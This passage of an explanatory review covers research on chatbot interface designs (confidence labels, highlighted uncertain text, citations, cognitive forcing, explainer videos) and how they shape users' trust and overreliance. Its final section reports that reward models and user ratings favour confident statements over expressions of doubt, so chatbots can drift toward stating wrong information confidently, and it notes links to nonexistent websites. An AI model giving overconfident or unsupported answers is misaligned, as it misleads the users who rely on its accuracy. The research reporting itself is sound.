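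Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest why confidence labels are hard to use. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. A user who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will check less than one who expects 15 wrong answers in 100, so the same accurate number can lead one user to rely on the chatbot appropriately and another to rely on it too much.

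Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of all the displays, and plain labels produced the highest. The difference was small, but it is a reason not to choose a design by asking people which one they like.

### Highlighted passages

Highlighting uncertain words or sentences shows users which parts of an answer to check, which a single label for the whole answer doesn't do. This should save them effort. One of the interviewees suggested highlighting without being prompted.

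Highlighting parts of an answer has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers, and another in which colour-coding by factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) tried highlighting in product searches, where a language-model tool occasionally gave wrong information about cars. Users were satisfied with the tool even when they made less accurate decisions, so the designers could not have told from users' satisfaction that they needed help.

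Blanchard and colleagues count highlighting among the cues that have changed behaviour, but doubt that many organisations will adopt it, since it marks their own product's answers as unreliable. They also review an experiment with 400 people and two kinds of task, in which Bo and colleagues (2025) compared highlighting, a permanent disclaimer, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people became more reluctant to accept advice without getting better at choosing which advice to accept.

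### Citations

A citation lets users check an answer, and it also suggests that the answer was researched. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link made the chatbot seem to have looked into the question before answering, though the same person had also followed links to websites that didn't exist.

In the 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas explanations only make it feel complete. Sources also raised participants' confidence and made the answers seem more credible. Participants who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but still accepted some wrong ones.

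People therefore benefit from the links only if they open them, but the links add credibility even when unopened. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the source icons were part of a screenshot, so nobody could open them, and half the answers above them were wrong. The icons alone still gave people a better impression of the chatbot than a percentage or a speech bubble did.

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they checked answers some of the time, 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. Among the most common methods were looking up more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. These figures are self-reported, and other studies have found that users often don't open the links they are given.

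Interviewees wanted the relevant passage to appear next to the claim it supports, preferably in an expandable section in the chat. This would save effort and expose many of the links that, as journalists found in the EBU study, don't support the claims they accompany. But it wouldn't help much when the chatbot correctly quotes an outdated page.

### Several answers side by side

If a chatbot showed several answers to a factual question, users would see that it might have answered differently. Conflicting answers would reveal an error, but matching answers could make users too confident. Few people compare answers on their own. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing different chatbots' answers was one of the least common ways of checking them.

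When a chatbot shows several suggestions for a creative task at once, users can see how alike they are and choose a less obvious one. An earlier experiment cited in *From Use to Oversight*, by Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), found that seeing several suggestions at once can help writers come up with ideas but may also tire them with decisions. There is much less evidence on whether seeing several factual answers helps people find the right one.

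### Making users think first

Some interfaces make users do something before they can accept a chatbot's answer, such as committing to their own. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Committing to an answer first gives users something to compare with the chatbot's, but it doesn't show them how accurate the chatbot is.

In an experiment that predates ChatGPT, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the approach with nutrition decisions in which the AI sometimes gave bad suggestions, and found that it can reduce overreliance. The implied answers that Bo and colleagues tested in 2025 also make users draw the conclusion themselves, and there the extra effort made people more reluctant to rely on the AI without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who chose to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot relied less on its errors,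 but people forced to write a first answer may just type anything.

The effort of thinking of one's own answer is easiest to justify where errors are common or serious. Suppose it takes a minute per question. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, 100 questions take 100 extra minutes and give the user a chance to catch 20 errors, or one every five minutes. At 98% accuracy there are only two errors to catch, or one every 50 minutes, even if the user never misses one. That could be worthwhile for drug doses but hardly for film trivia. A product that demands the same effort for both will probably annoy users, who will click through without doing it.

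### Explaining what a chatbot is

Companies and schools can also try to correct people's ideas about how chatbots work directly. Lin cites research in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one, and a short lesson could correct that mistake.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 study of 470 American adults without specialist knowledge. It tested three video lessons, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools and suggested uses, and a third presented them as companions that might connect with people. A control group saw no video.

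The companion video led people to attribute more mental abilities, such as having intentions, to language models. Their ratings averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But they didn't trust the models' output more. Their trust averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video. A design can therefore make a chatbot seem more humanlike without making people more confident that its answers are right.

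Viewers of the machine and tool videos also became more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. They had only watched a video and hadn't practised, so their added confidence had little to do with skill.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people, who also answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious chatbot called Theta, whose responses came from GPT-4o, was right half the time. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones contained a contradiction. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos did not significantly change that rate.

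Participants agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants were right about 45% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The researchers suggest that many people already held false beliefs about these topics, which the wrong answers confirmed.

The machine video had one effect, which was to make viewers rely even less on answers that contradicted themselves. Participants across all groups agreed with 62% of these answers, compared with 85% of the others, while viewers of the machine video agreed with 57%. Chen and colleagues see this as healthy scepticism. It couldn't improve anyone's judgement in their experiment, because contradictory answers were right as often as the rest, but it would be useful with a chatbot that contradicts itself mainly when it is wrong.

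*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* also found that explaining the mechanism had no significant effect on people's trust or on their confidence in deciding whether to rely on the model.

### When understanding backfires

Rismani and colleagues expected people to supervise a writing assistant better if they understood it. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of such tools to write a cover letter under time pressure, using an assistant that suggested the next sentence. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, while the other watched a video that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

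The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Their finished letters also contained more errors, as counted by the program Grammarly. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, what share they accepted or how much they edited them. All participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions.

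Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. But some people who watched the longer video may simply have been more tired, since it lasted nearly nine minutes instead of about four. They also did worse on a basic question about whether the assistant used AI. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. The main experiment was larger, but still small enough that repeating it could give a different result.

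Knowing more about AI has no consistent effect either. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed magical, which suggests that knowledge makes people more sober about it. But in the experiment with law school admission problems, people who knew more about AI judged their own results less accurately.

The most encouraging result comes from telling people where an AI system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), also in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, found in three domains that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Users who know that a model often misquotes sources, or does worse in Hindi than in English, can tell which answers to check. Knowing that it predicts the next word doesn't help them choose, because that applies equally to every answer.

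Descriptions of a chatbot's weak points must be updated as models change. A user who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT makes mistakes in school mathematics would now be checking the wrong things. Somebody has to test each new model and tell users what has changed, but a company may not want to advertise its product's weak points.

### Why companies may prefer a confident tone

In public, companies and their researchers have mostly given reasons for more caution. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues cites the company's rules for its models, under which expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Warren and colleagues, four of whom worked at Meta during the research, suggest that displays should err on the side of low confidence because confident mistakes reduce trust more.

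Users' ratings tend to favor confident answers. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined scored plain statements far above expressions of doubt, and participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues preferred false answers to refusals. A company that trains its models on such ratings can end up with a confident chatbot without intending to. Features that help users check answers can also conflict with convenience. Rismani and colleagues note that developers of writing assistants often try to remove friction, while most of these features add some.

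Caution may hurt a company less than the ratings of single answers suggest. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot as a whole, including whether they intended to use it again. Those who had received frequent refusals rated it about as highly as those who had received none. Only people with a strong need for definite answers gave lower ratings to the chatbots that refused, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.
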